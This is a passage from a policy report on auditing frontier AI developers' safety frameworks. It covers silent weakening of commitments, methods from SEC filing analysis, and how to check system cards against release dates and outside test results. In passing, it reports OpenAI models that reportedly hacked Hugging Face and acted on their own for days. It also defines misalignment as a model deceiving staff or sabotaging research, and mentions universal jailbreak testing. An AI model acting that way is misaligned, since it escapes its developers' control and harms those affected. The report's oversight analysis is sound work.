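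Zhu treats a list that follows "including" as part of the commitment, so dropping an item is a material change. A list that follows "for example" is only an illustration, so the developer can shorten it without changing the commitment.

The model has to quote both versions and give a reason for each label. A "removed" label needs a second search, as "absent" does in a check against the law. The first pass in Zhu's study marked several commitments as removed when a weaker successor existed elsewhere. The redline provides another check, because every marked passage should match a commitment the model has traced or an edit it has classified as immaterial.

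### Whether the developer's account reveals the change

In the last stage, the reviewer reads only the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. Zhu calls a change *announced* if a reader could learn from this account that the commitment changed and in which direction. For example, a reader of Meta's change log can see that the measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

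A change is *partly announced* if the account includes the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction of the change. For example, Microsoft used to promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. Its change log lists this only as "adjusting the update cadence". A change is *silent* if the account doesn't cover it even in general terms.

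Two of Zhu's examples show how much can depend on a few words:

| | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | OpenAI, Beta to version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | When a model speeds up AI research enough to count as dangerous | Access for outsiders |
| Before | AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "continue to enable external research and government access" |
| After | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | A clause that leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion |
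| Developer's account | The company had "sharpened" its definitions | None of the twelve changelog items mentions it |
| Zhu's verdict | Weakened, partly announced | Weakened, silent |

Google DeepMind's threshold no longer includes an example figure or baseline years, which makes it harder to tell when a model has crossed it. The wording also changed from a model that "can" be used to accelerate AI development to the degree described to one that "has been". Read literally, the new wording means that a model reaches the threshold only after the acceleration has happened.

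### How much goes unannounced

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account doesn't identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways, because readers may disagree about whether a partial announcement is good enough:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of its safety framework. It announced 28, partly announced 31 and made 27 silently. The strict rate, which includes partly announced changes, is 67% (58 of 86), and the lenient rate, which counts only silent ones, is 31% (27 of 86).

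Zhu traced twelve revisions, which produced 710 rows of old and new commitments. Eight of the revisions came with a written account and contained 392 material changes. Of these changes, 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64% (252 of 392). The lenient rate is 30% because it counts only the silent changes.

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Counting the 88 material changes in those revisions as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%. On the other hand, the total of 392 changes excludes the five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, where a patient reader could find every change.

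The rates also depend on how finely a reviewer divides the text, because one changelog line may cover several related commitments. When Zhu grouped the changes by section and counted a section as announced if the account revealed any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Across all twelve revisions, developers weakened, removed or relocated commitments in 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments, or 75%. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to 48% of all material changes. The 75% therefore doesn't show that the frameworks as a whole became weaker.

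On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were almost the same, at 33% and 30%. Developers seem to mention the general subject of a change about as often for weakenings as for strengthenings, but they are less likely to state the direction of the change when it is a weakening.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model became too capable for the security measures in place. The closest successor in version 3.0 is a promise to delay development as needed, but only while Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors.

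Anthropic (2026) explained the change at some length, saying that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might not be able to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. The announcement describes the new policy as making "more realistic unilateral commitments" but doesn't contain the word "pause". By contrast, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, mentions the old pause commitment in the first point of its summary.

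Zhu nevertheless codes the removal of the pause as announced, because the post describes a general loosening of unilateral commitments. Zhu first coded the removal of a promise to delete model weights in some circumstances as partly announced, then changed it to announced because of the same passage. Another reader could reasonably have coded both as partly announced.

Other changes are easier to classify. Version 2.2 committed Anthropic to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and version 3.0 dropped that commitment without comment. Version 2.2 also described plans for security audits, including periodic testing by well-known independent experts. Anthropic's separate compliance framework covers testing and independent review more generally, but the announcement doesn't connect the two.

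Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, was more direct in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*. He acknowledged that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause alone, but pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. In the LessWrong comments on the post, a critic argued that the old policy was worded as unconditional. How much the policy weakened depends partly on who is right. Zhu's method compares the texts and ignores employees' personal posts, which seems the right rule for a regulator too, since a company can disown such posts.

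Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times and published a redline each time. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic.

### How reliable the coding is

A Claude model did the first pass of the coding, and a program checked its quotations against the documents. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked 45 of the others, which led to one correction. To test the coding, Zhu ran the model three more times without showing it the earlier answers. The runs agreed closely with one another on whether a change was material (an alpha of 0.92 to 0.94) and on the label (0.90 to 0.91). They agreed less closely on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent (0.76 to 0.80).

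The model runs also used "partly announced" much more often than Zhu had. Zhu reread all 249 rows on which any run disagreed with the existing codes, asked fresh copies of the model to code those rows blind, and reconsidered the 92 that were still in dispute. This changed 125 announcement codes, 84 of them from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, so an agency that had stopped after its first careful review would have reported that about half of all changes were completely silent.

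Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. They agreed with Zhu almost perfectly on materiality (0.94 and 1.00), but only moderately on announcement (0.59 and 0.60). Under Krippendorff's guideline, values below 0.667 are too weak even for tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were between "announced" and "partly announced". The strict rate on the sample was 58% with Zhu's codes and 52% and 55% with the two models' codes, so the choice of coder affected the overall rate less than the individual verdicts.

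No human coded independently of Zhu, who also wrote the rules and settled the disputes. Agreement between models shows that different Claude models apply those rules in similar ways, which is weaker evidence than agreement with a second expert. All the models came from Anthropic, whose own revisions accounted for 165 of the 392 changes. A regulator repeating the exercise should add a model from another company and have a person independently code a sample.

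The finding that developers say less about weakenings is the least reliable, because it depends on the distinction the coders found hardest to make. The pattern held in seven of the eight revisions, but four of the eight contained four or fewer strengthenings each. The evidence is better for the broader finding that developers' accounts leave out the details of most changes.

### Innocent explanations for silence

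Developers may not have meant to conceal a silent change, and Zhu doesn't infer intent from the results. The people who write a changelog may describe a revision by theme, as they understood it, without noticing every commitment that changed. Zhu compares this with Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which specialisation kept any one part of NASA from seeing the whole problem.

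That would explain incomplete changelogs, but not why they would omit changes that weaken the framework more often than changes that strengthen it. Zhu suggests that organisations tend to publicise new measures more than loosened ones. This need not be deliberate, because the staff who write the changelog may be the ones who pushed for the new measures.

A developer may also have changed only its public text and kept the same internal practice, or learned that an old commitment was badly designed. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell such adaptation from weakening if the company doesn't explain the change. When a company explains, a weakening can look quite reasonable. In 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

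The explanation for a change is sometimes in another document, where a reviewer who reads only the changelog would miss it. For example, the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section, with five headings, on changes to the policy since the previous report.

Zhu had no comparison group, such as revisions to companies' annual reports, so the study can't show whether 64% is unusually high.

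### Outside monitoring and the companies' replies

The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs a public tracker called Watchtower that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. The group also looks for releases that seem to break a company's framework. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several such cases and the companies' replies. The group doesn't calculate a rate or test how consistently its staff judge the policy edits.

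OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated it "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. The Midas Project also asked Google about new risk evaluations for an updated version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of an earlier model applied, and later said that Google had done additional ones.

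xAI's August 2025 framework already contained its 50% limit for dishonesty on the MASK test. A week later, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and it argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Zhu's archive shows that in June 2026 xAI replaced the limit with general criteria for acceptable risk that contain no number, and published no explanation.

An official who had logged the earlier dispute would know to look at that clause first. After any public argument about what a commitment means, the next version is worth checking to see whether the company has quietly settled the argument in its own favour.

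### What the law requires when a framework changes

Both California and the EU require some explanation of a revision. The table compares SB 53, as published by Public.Law, with the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025):

| | SB 53 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | A "material modification" | Any update |
| What the developer must explain | A justification for the modification | How and why the framework changed, with a version number and date |
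| Deadline | Publish within 30 days | Give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update |
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, or sooner if the developer has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate |

Zhu argues that neither duty gives readers what they need. A company can justify a revision in general terms without identifying any changed commitment, and it can describe "how" a framework changed with a line such as "made safeguard requirements less prescriptive". The AI Office could read "how" more strictly, especially since, under the Code, signatories must interpret its measures in light of their purpose.

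SB 53's duty to justify material modifications has had no visible effect on silence so far. The strict rate of silence was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five after it, although eight revisions are too few to draw a conclusion about the law. Zhu counted 44 material changes in the June 2026 revision of xAI's framework and found no account of them. If SB 53 covers xAI and these changes amount to a "material modification", which the Act doesn't define, the company owed the public a justification by the end of July, and California's officials could ask for it.

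Zhu proposes that developers be required to list every material change to a commitment and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline would also satisfy this requirement. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy is the best evidence for the idea, since the redline showed two changes that the written accounts had not properly explained. There is little evidence that longer lists work better. Microsoft's six changelog items covered 21 material changes, with a strict rate of 86%, while OpenAI's twelve covered 42, with a strict rate of 57%. Both companies wrote one item for every three and a half changes, so the number of items alone can't explain the difference.

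A duty to list changes has weaknesses too. A company could bury an important change among dozens of trivial ones, and a redline doesn't identify which edits matter. Developers and regulators would still disagree about what is material. Some companies might respond by making fewer specific commitments, since they would have to list and explain any later change to them.

A regulator can get much of the benefit without a new law. The model's comparisons for Zhu's twelve revisions averaged 59 rows each. At three minutes a row, an official could read one full comparison in about three hours, then send the developer a list of the changes missing from its account and ask for corrections.

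## What text analysis of company filings teaches

Investors compared successive versions of company documents long before anyone did so with safety frameworks. Companies publicly traded in the United States must file an annual report, called a 10-K, and shorter quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them online. SEC staff must review every company's annual reports at least once every three years, according to *Textual Classification of SEC Comment Letters* (2019). Researchers therefore have decades of filings from thousands of companies, and can test their predictions against share prices, corrected accounts and enforcement cases.

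### What a changed report predicts

Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018), in *Lazy Prices*, compared each company's filings from 1995 to 2014 with its filings from a year earlier. They measured similarity in four ways. One of them, Jaccard similarity, ignores how often a word occurs and looks only at whether it occurs:

Jaccard similarity = different words found in both documents / different words found in either

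"We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of their six distinct words, so they score 0.83. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect weakness in sales" share two of eight, so they score 0.25. Of the other three measures, one accounts for word frequency, another counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other, and the third counts the words that a program such as Microsoft Word's Track Changes marks.

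Each month, Cohen and colleagues sorted companies into five groups by how much the text of their filings had changed, then followed their shares for three months. Shares in the group that had changed least outperformed shares in the group that had changed most by 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month, depending on the measure, or as much as 7% a year. The much larger figure in the paper's abstract, 1.88 points a month, applies only to changes in the risk factors section, and Cohen and colleagues describe their results for individual sections as suggestive.

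Companies that rewrote their reports also had lower profits and more bankruptcies afterward. About 86% of the changes were negative in tone, perhaps because shareholders sue more often over omitted bad news than over omitted good news.

"Lazy Prices" uses the medical-products company Baxter as its main example. In its report for 2009, Baxter changed a warning about possible "additional charges" for its Colleague infusion pump to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". It also used the word "recall" 50% more often than the year before. The share price barely moved when Baxter filed the report in February 2010. About two months later, it fell by more than 20% around the time The New York Times reported on a regulatory crackdown and then a recall.

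For a safety framework, these measures would be even less informative than a redline. Jaccard similarity counts each distinct word once, so if "will" and "may" both appear elsewhere in a framework, a developer can replace "will" with "may" in its most important promise and the old and new versions will still get the maximum score of 1.

### Why investors missed the changes

The average 10-K in the study had about 44,000 words, and 10-Ks became roughly six times longer over the period. Financial tables normally show last year's figures beside this year's, but the text has no such comparison, so readers have to find the old report and compare the two themselves.

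Few readers seem to have compared filings with the previous year's version. Cohen and colleagues used the SEC's download records to identify filings whose readers had also downloaded the previous year's. When more readers had done this, prices reacted sooner and the later share-price effect was weaker. The effect was also concentrated in the two-thirds of filings that made no explicit comparison with an earlier period. This evidence is indirect, because someone who downloads two reports may not compare them, but it adds to the case for requiring redlines of safety frameworks.

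The pattern has lasted. Que Nguyen (2026), not the Nguyen who co-wrote *Lazy Prices*, repeated the test on the 1,000 largest US stocks up to September 2025. The third of companies with the most stable text outperformed the third with the most changes by 2.9% a year, and the gap was wider after 2014 than before. Nguyen works for Research Affiliates, an asset manager with a commercial interest in such signals.

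Nguyen's best example is Citigroup, whose similarity score fell from 0.72 to 0.50 in the annual report it filed in February 2008, while the scores of other large banks rose slightly. Citigroup had stopped using a measure of return on risk featured in earlier years. But the method gave little warning about Enron, WorldCom or Silicon Valley Bank. It works when a company has to disclose that its situation is getting worse, but not when the company hides the problem or collapses between reports. It would also miss a developer that quietly stopped following its safety framework, because the unchanged text would get a perfect similarity score.

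### Word lists from the wrong field

Early researchers often judged a document's tone by counting negative words from a general-purpose list. *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) tested the widely used Harvard list on 10-Ks from 1994 to 2008. Almost three-quarters of the words it counted as negative usually aren't negative in finance, such as "liability", an ordinary accounting term. Loughran and McDonald built a separate list for financial documents, which became a standard tool.

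Lists of positive words had similar problems. In *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis* (2015), Loughran and McDonald estimated that Diction, a commonly used program, probably misclassified about 83% of the words it counted as optimistic in 10-Ks. Its optimistic words included "security" and "power".

A tool that judges tone by counting words would do even worse on safety frameworks, because a careful account of how a model might help someone build a weapon contains more alarming words than a framework that avoids the subject. Language models take context into account, so they are much less likely to make this mistake, but they can still misread specialised terms, such as "High" and "Critical", which OpenAI uses for its thresholds. An agency can reduce such errors by giving the model each framework's definitions. Even if a model has done well on finance or privacy documents, the agency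 still needs to test it on safety frameworks.

### Predicting misreporting from the text

In *What Are You Saying?*, Brown, Crowley and Elliott (2020) tried to identify companies that misstate their accounts. They analysed 131,528 annual reports filed between 1994 and 2012 with a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear together and estimates how much of a document each group takes up. They trained their system on five years of reports and known misreporting, then used it to score the next year's reports.

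The accuracy measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen misreported filing gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Evidence of misreporting | Topics only | Financial data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | 0.680 | 0.708 | 0.742 |
| Restated accounts | 0.616 | 0.597 | 0.632 |
| Amended annual report | 0.616 | 0.589 | 0.630 |

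The text therefore added something to the numbers, but not much. In the enforcement cases, companies that misreported tended to write more about rising income and mergers, and less about credit agreements and some kinds of risk. Several of these patterns reversed in later years, so a model that was never retrained would have gone out of date.

Misreporting affected less than 2% of filings, so even the best of these models would raise many false alarms. Suppose 150 of 10,000 filings are misreported and the agency wants to catch half of them. With an AUC of 0.742 and scores that follow bell curves, it would correctly flag 75 filings and wrongly flag nearly 1,800, about 18% of the honest ones. The CFA Institute (2017), an association of investment professionals, similarly considered another text-based fraud score useful for raising red flags but likely to produce "a frustratingly high percentage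 of false positives".

A newer test was more discouraging. In *Do Companies Reveal Their Own Fraud?*, Amin and Aßenmacher (2025) trained classifiers on the management-discussion sections of reports up to 2008 and tested them on reports from 2011. Only 64 of the 2,408 test reports were fraudulent, so the 97% accuracy of several text-based classifiers was no better than calling every report honest. Classifiers that used tabular data instead of text did better.

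The labels are also unreliable. Frauds took about six and a half years to detect on average, and researchers have to label undetected frauds as honest. Some of the "false alarms" in these studies may therefore be real frauds.

### How the SEC used its own tools

The SEC began with simple word counts after the 2008 financial crisis. *The Role of Big Data, Machine Learning, and AI in Assessing Risks* (Bauguess, 2017), a speech by the agency's acting chief economist, describes an early experiment in which staff searched old filings for mentions of credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against a borrower's default that contributed to the crisis. Three banks mentioned them in 1998 and more than 100 companies had by 2004, but the big increase came in 2009, too late to warn anyone. Even an earlier increase would have helped only if somebody had known to search for that term.

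Staff then turned to topic models, which don't need a search term, to find unusual disclosures in company filings. They also experimented with sorting the tips and complaints the agency receives. For investment advisers, they built a two-stage system. The first stage searched advisers' filings for unusual topics and negative tone. The second combined those results with the outcomes of past examinations to predict which advisers posed a risk.

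In tests on past data, this system was five times better than chance at finding language that might merit a referral to the enforcement division. Bauguess didn't say what share of advisers merited a referral. If it was one in fifty, a list five times better than chance would still be wrong about nine advisers in ten. Bauguess acknowledged the false alarms and said that high scores often had innocent explanations.

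Staff used the scores to help decide whom to examine first. Bauguess insisted that a score should never be the only basis for an enforcement action, which still needs witnesses or documents. An AI regulator could likewise question a developer because of a model's finding, but not penalize it on that finding alone.

### Writing for machine readers

Companies noticed that software was reading their filings. Automated downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, according to *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a digest from NBER, an American economic research organisation.

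*How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether companies change their wording when software reads their filings. It used the publication of Loughran and McDonald's word list in 2011 as a natural experiment, because companies could then see which words financial software was likely to count against them. Companies with many machine readers cut back on those words after 2011, compared with words that appeared only on lists made for human readers. Speech-analysis software also rated their executives as sounding more positive and excited.

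Cao and colleagues' 2023 version adds a similar test based on BERT, a language model released in 2018. The effect was stronger among companies that needed to raise money and among those with less to fear from lawsuits. Legal liability seems to restrain this behaviour, which is a good sign for laws such as SB 53 that ban misleading statements.

Newer models have different weaknesses. Some companies now draft their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026). Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, has students try this in class. The students can reorder a filing's sections but not rewrite them, and some models give less weight to whatever ends up in the middle. Other students then try to undo the effect.

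### What this could look like in a safety framework

A frontier developer would have little reason to avoid gloomy words, because a regulator's model would be checking for required elements and firm commitments. It would do better to write text that passes those checks at the lowest cost:

| Tactic | Why a model might accept it | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the law's wording under matching headings | Every question finds a relevant passage | Require details of who does what, and when |
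| Separate a promise from its exceptions | The quotation is genuine and firmly worded | Search for every condition and definition that affects it |
| Change a definition and leave the promises alone | The commitments look identical to last year's | Compare the definitions first |
| Put the weakest material in the middle | The model may overlook it | Check one section at a time, or repeat the check with the sections reordered |

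Suppose a company promises on page 4 of its framework that it "will not deploy" a model above its critical threshold, but says on page 31 that a model is above the threshold only once the chief executive has said so in writing. A language model that grades only the first passage would rate the commitment as firm, although the company has kept full discretion.

Keeping the method secret would help only slightly to prevent gaming. Brown and colleagues argue that topic models are hard to game because the words in each topic and their weights depend on one another. A regulator checking for ten matters listed in a statute can't hide its questions like that. It can keep its prompts and test documents private, but it is better protected because an official can read a 40-page framework from start to finish, which the SEC can't do for every filing.

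Some adaptation by developers would be welcome. If a developer knows that the regulator's model checks for the name of an outside assessor, it may name one, and officials can then contact that assessor. A company can easily drop a negative word, but it may have to answer for a specific claim that turns out to be false. A regulator should therefore prefer questions whose answers someone can check.

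### Where the comparison breaks down

As with privacy policies, the most important difference from frontier AI developers' documents is the number of companies. The return gap of 2.9% a year is an average over hundreds of stocks, and many companies that rewrote their reports still did well. An investor can be wrong about nearly half of the stocks and still make money, but a regulator overseeing a dozen developers can't accept that error rate.

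The shortage of training examples would be even worse for a model that predicted false statements. If about 1.5% of frameworks contained false statements, the same rate as for misreported accounts, a dozen developers each publishing one framework a year would produce a false one roughly every five or six years. By contrast, Brown and colleagues had 505 misreported filings in their enforcement sample alone.

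Financial researchers can also eventually find out which filings were wrong. Auditors check the accounts each year, companies restate figures that turn out to be false, and the SEC publishes its enforcement cases. Nothing comparable yet exists for safety frameworks, although independent evaluations under Illinois law may provide some of this evidence. If false statements in the first frameworks, which appeared in September 2023, took as long to detect as the average accounting fraud, they would be found in 2030.

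Annual reports also follow a standard form, the 10-K, which always has the same 15 parts, so software can compare one company's risk factors with another's. But companies labelled the parts so inconsistently that Cohen and colleagues had to process the filings many times, and Amin and Aßenmacher resorted to a commercial extraction service. Safety frameworks have no common form, so a regulator that wants to compare them will have to match their sections first and have someone check the matches.

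## Checking claims against release dates, outside tests and public statements

A reviewer can check a frontier developer's documents against the date it released a model, the model's scores in tests run by others, and what the company told reporters. Outsiders can see all three, though they can't monitor the developer's safeguards the way researchers monitored apps.

### Turning a document into a list of claims

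The procedure has five steps:

1. List every statement that an outside record could confirm or refute, with its date, the exact model version and any conditions.
2. Gather the records: release announcements, API changelogs, independent test reports, securities filings, interviews and archived web pages.
3. Match each claim with the records that concern the same thing.
4. Label each pair "consistent", "contradictory" or "not comparable".
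5. Send every contradiction to a person.

A language model can do the first and third steps and propose the labels. Many sentences in a system card will be left off the list because no outside record could refute them. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the company's cyber safeguards as the product of an "intensive, months-long" effort. It also states that the UK AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. An official can check the second claim by asking the institute.

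Each entry needs the original wording as well as a summary. OpenAI wrote that its monitoring covered "all internal Codex usage using standard scaffolds" (a scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools). If the summary leaves out "using standard scaffolds", the reviewer will be checking a broader claim than OpenAI made.

### When the documentation appeared

The timing check is the most mechanical. For each transparency report due under SB 53, the reviewer compares the model's release date with the report's publication date. A language model can help find the dates in blog posts, release notes and PDF covers, and an ordinary program can calculate the gap between them.

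Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is a useful test case, although it came out before the law took effect. The campaign group PauseAI says in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that anyone could use the model for free from 25 March 2025. On 2 April a spokesperson said model cards were "forthcoming" (Fortune, 2025). A day later, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release "experimental". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the public got access.

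The card was also thin. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called it "meager". A longer report followed in late June, which Fortune (2025) described as months after the full release. But Google had written in the card that its next technical report would come only after the 2.5 series became generally available. Whether the longer report was late therefore depends on which release the delay is measured from.

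Calling a release "experimental" would not be enough to exempt it under SB 53, because a company would struggle to show that free access for everyone fits the law's exception for evaluation.

OpenAI was also late in 2025, publishing the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after release. But it published the GPT-5.3-Codex card on the day it released the model, 5 February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Google had also improved by then, publishing Gemini 3's card at launch, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted on his blog.

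The "Deep Think" update that the Midas Project questioned is a harder case. Google released it on 12 February and said that Gemini 3 Pro's evaluations covered it because it ran on that model. But Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. On 19 February, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher concludes that Deep Think had probably been running on the new model all week, before the card was published.

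That is plausible but unproven, because letting the same model reason for longer can also raise its score. But Google had treated earlier versions of Deep Think as needing their own assessment. It gave the Gemini 2.5 version a separate model card, and when it launched Gemini 3, it said the Deep Think version was still in safety testing (AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*). Whether the February update was a "substantially modified" model is a legal question, but an official could start by asking Google which model weights the mode used.

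These cases suggest some rules for the check:

- Record experimental, preview and general release as separate dates.
- Confirm that the document covers the version that people could use.
- Check the printed date against the agency's own archive. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is marked "published/updated AUG 01, 2025", so a reader can't tell whether an earlier version existed.
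- Convert times to one time zone. A card posted in California in the evening appears the next day in Brussels.

### One clause in OpenAI's framework

GPT-5.3-Codex would pass the timing check, but the Midas Project complained that the model lacked misalignment safeguards. The group argued that this broke SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

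OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. The two sides disagreed about what the rating required. The answer is in one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has separate cells for the threshold, the risk and the safeguards:

| Cell | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations |
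| Risk | More cyberattacks; also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that can bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its ability to manage every other risk |
| Safeguards | Among others, High-standard safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" |

Misalignment here means a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The table mentions autonomy under the risk but not under the safeguards.

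In a note in the system card, OpenAI said the misalignment safeguards address the risk described beside them, so a model without long-range autonomy doesn't need them. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The safeguards cell supports Calvin's view, because it already contains conditions such as "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could have added autonomy there if it had meant to.

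Another passage in the framework could support either side. In a table of possible responses to long-range autonomy, OpenAI calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High capabilities in any tracked category. Taken alone, that sentence would cover GPT-5.3-Codex whether or not it was autonomous, and the earlier models that OpenAI rated High for biology. But since the table is about responses to long-range autonomy, the sentence could also be read as applying only to models that have it.

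OpenAI's reading still depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said it hadn't shown any, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The card also describes results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours. OpenAI hadn't set a threshold, so none of this proves that the model had crossed one.

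If Calvin's reading is right, OpenAI's own card is strong evidence against the company. In it, OpenAI wrote that its monitoring of internal use happened after the fact, so it could not prevent harm well enough for a safeguards report. The framework's standard is also hard to apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the standard "super vague" because it mostly requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

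The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. An official looking into the case would also have to establish which document was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 in February. OpenAI has since designated its Frontier Governance Framework as that document. The framework's table of cyber risk tiers describes capabilities and gives examples but has no column for required safeguards, so a similar allegation would be harder to make under it.

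A language model could help by setting out both readings and the words that support each, but it would need the whole row and the definition of autonomy. If a search returned only the safeguards cell, the model would probably report a clear breach.

### Contradictions that disappear on inspection

The dispute reopened in July, after two OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable unreleased system, had reportedly operated on their own for days. The Midas Project's founder asked where the safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models …*). That was a fair question about these newer models, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex.

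Different versions are only one source of false contradictions:

| Earlier statement | Later statement | Why both can be true |
|---|---|---|
| February: OpenAI monitored all internal Codex use with standard scaffolds | August: it had not monitored every run in which a model used tools | The August statement also covers training runs and other internal uses |
| August: OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" cyber threshold | September: Astra had reached it | OpenAI had finished investigating, so the later statement replaced the earlier one |

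The August statements come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra in September. An official could still ask how much internal Codex use fell outside the "standard scaffolds".

Test scores cause similar problems. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as the most cyber-capable model it had deployed. But the security company Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, while the older GPT-5.2-thinking succeeded in 100%. A program that compared only these scores would flag OpenAI's claim as contradicted.

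Irregular ran the newer model in OpenAI's Codex software with web search on, but ran GPT-5.2-thinking in its own testing software, so each score reflects the software as well as the model. OpenAI's statement also rests on several other tests. The right label for the two scores is "not comparable". "Consistent" would be too strong, because the older model may actually be better at this kind of attack.

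Two testers can also get different scores because they use different sets of questions. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, a public test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, but OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges, for technical reasons. If another tester ran all 40 and the model did equally well on those 34, its score could be anywhere from 76.5% to 91.5% depending on the other six, so an outside score of 80% wouldn't contradict OpenAI's.

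Missing results can also distort comparisons within a single table. On OpenAI's simulated network exercises, the combined scores are 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 47% for GPT-5.2-thinking. But the older model has no result for four of the 15 exercises, and the 47% counts them as failures. On the 11 exercises with results for both models, GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten (91%) and GPT-5.2-thinking passed seven (64%), which reduces the newer model's lead from 33 percentage points to 27.

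### A contradiction that remains

OpenAI's text and table also contradict each other on the results for those exercises. In the text, OpenAI says that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved an exercise called "Leaked Token" and that no other earlier model solved any of the three exercises that GPT-5.3-Codex failed. In the table, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed "Leaked Token" and GPT-5.2-Codex passed it.

The combined score suggests that the text is wrong. The card gives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 60%, which is nine passes out of 15, and the table shows nine passes without "Leaked Token". A tenth pass would have made the score 67%. The table could still be wrong, though, because OpenAI may have calculated the combined scores from it.

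The mistake has no obvious effect on the safety decision, since GPT-5.3-Codex failed the exercise according to both sources. An official should ask OpenAI for a correction but shouldn't treat the error as evidence of deception. OpenAI had also patched the exercise after finding a flaw in it during the GPT-5.2-Codex release, so results from before and after the patch aren't comparable.

### How many differences to expect

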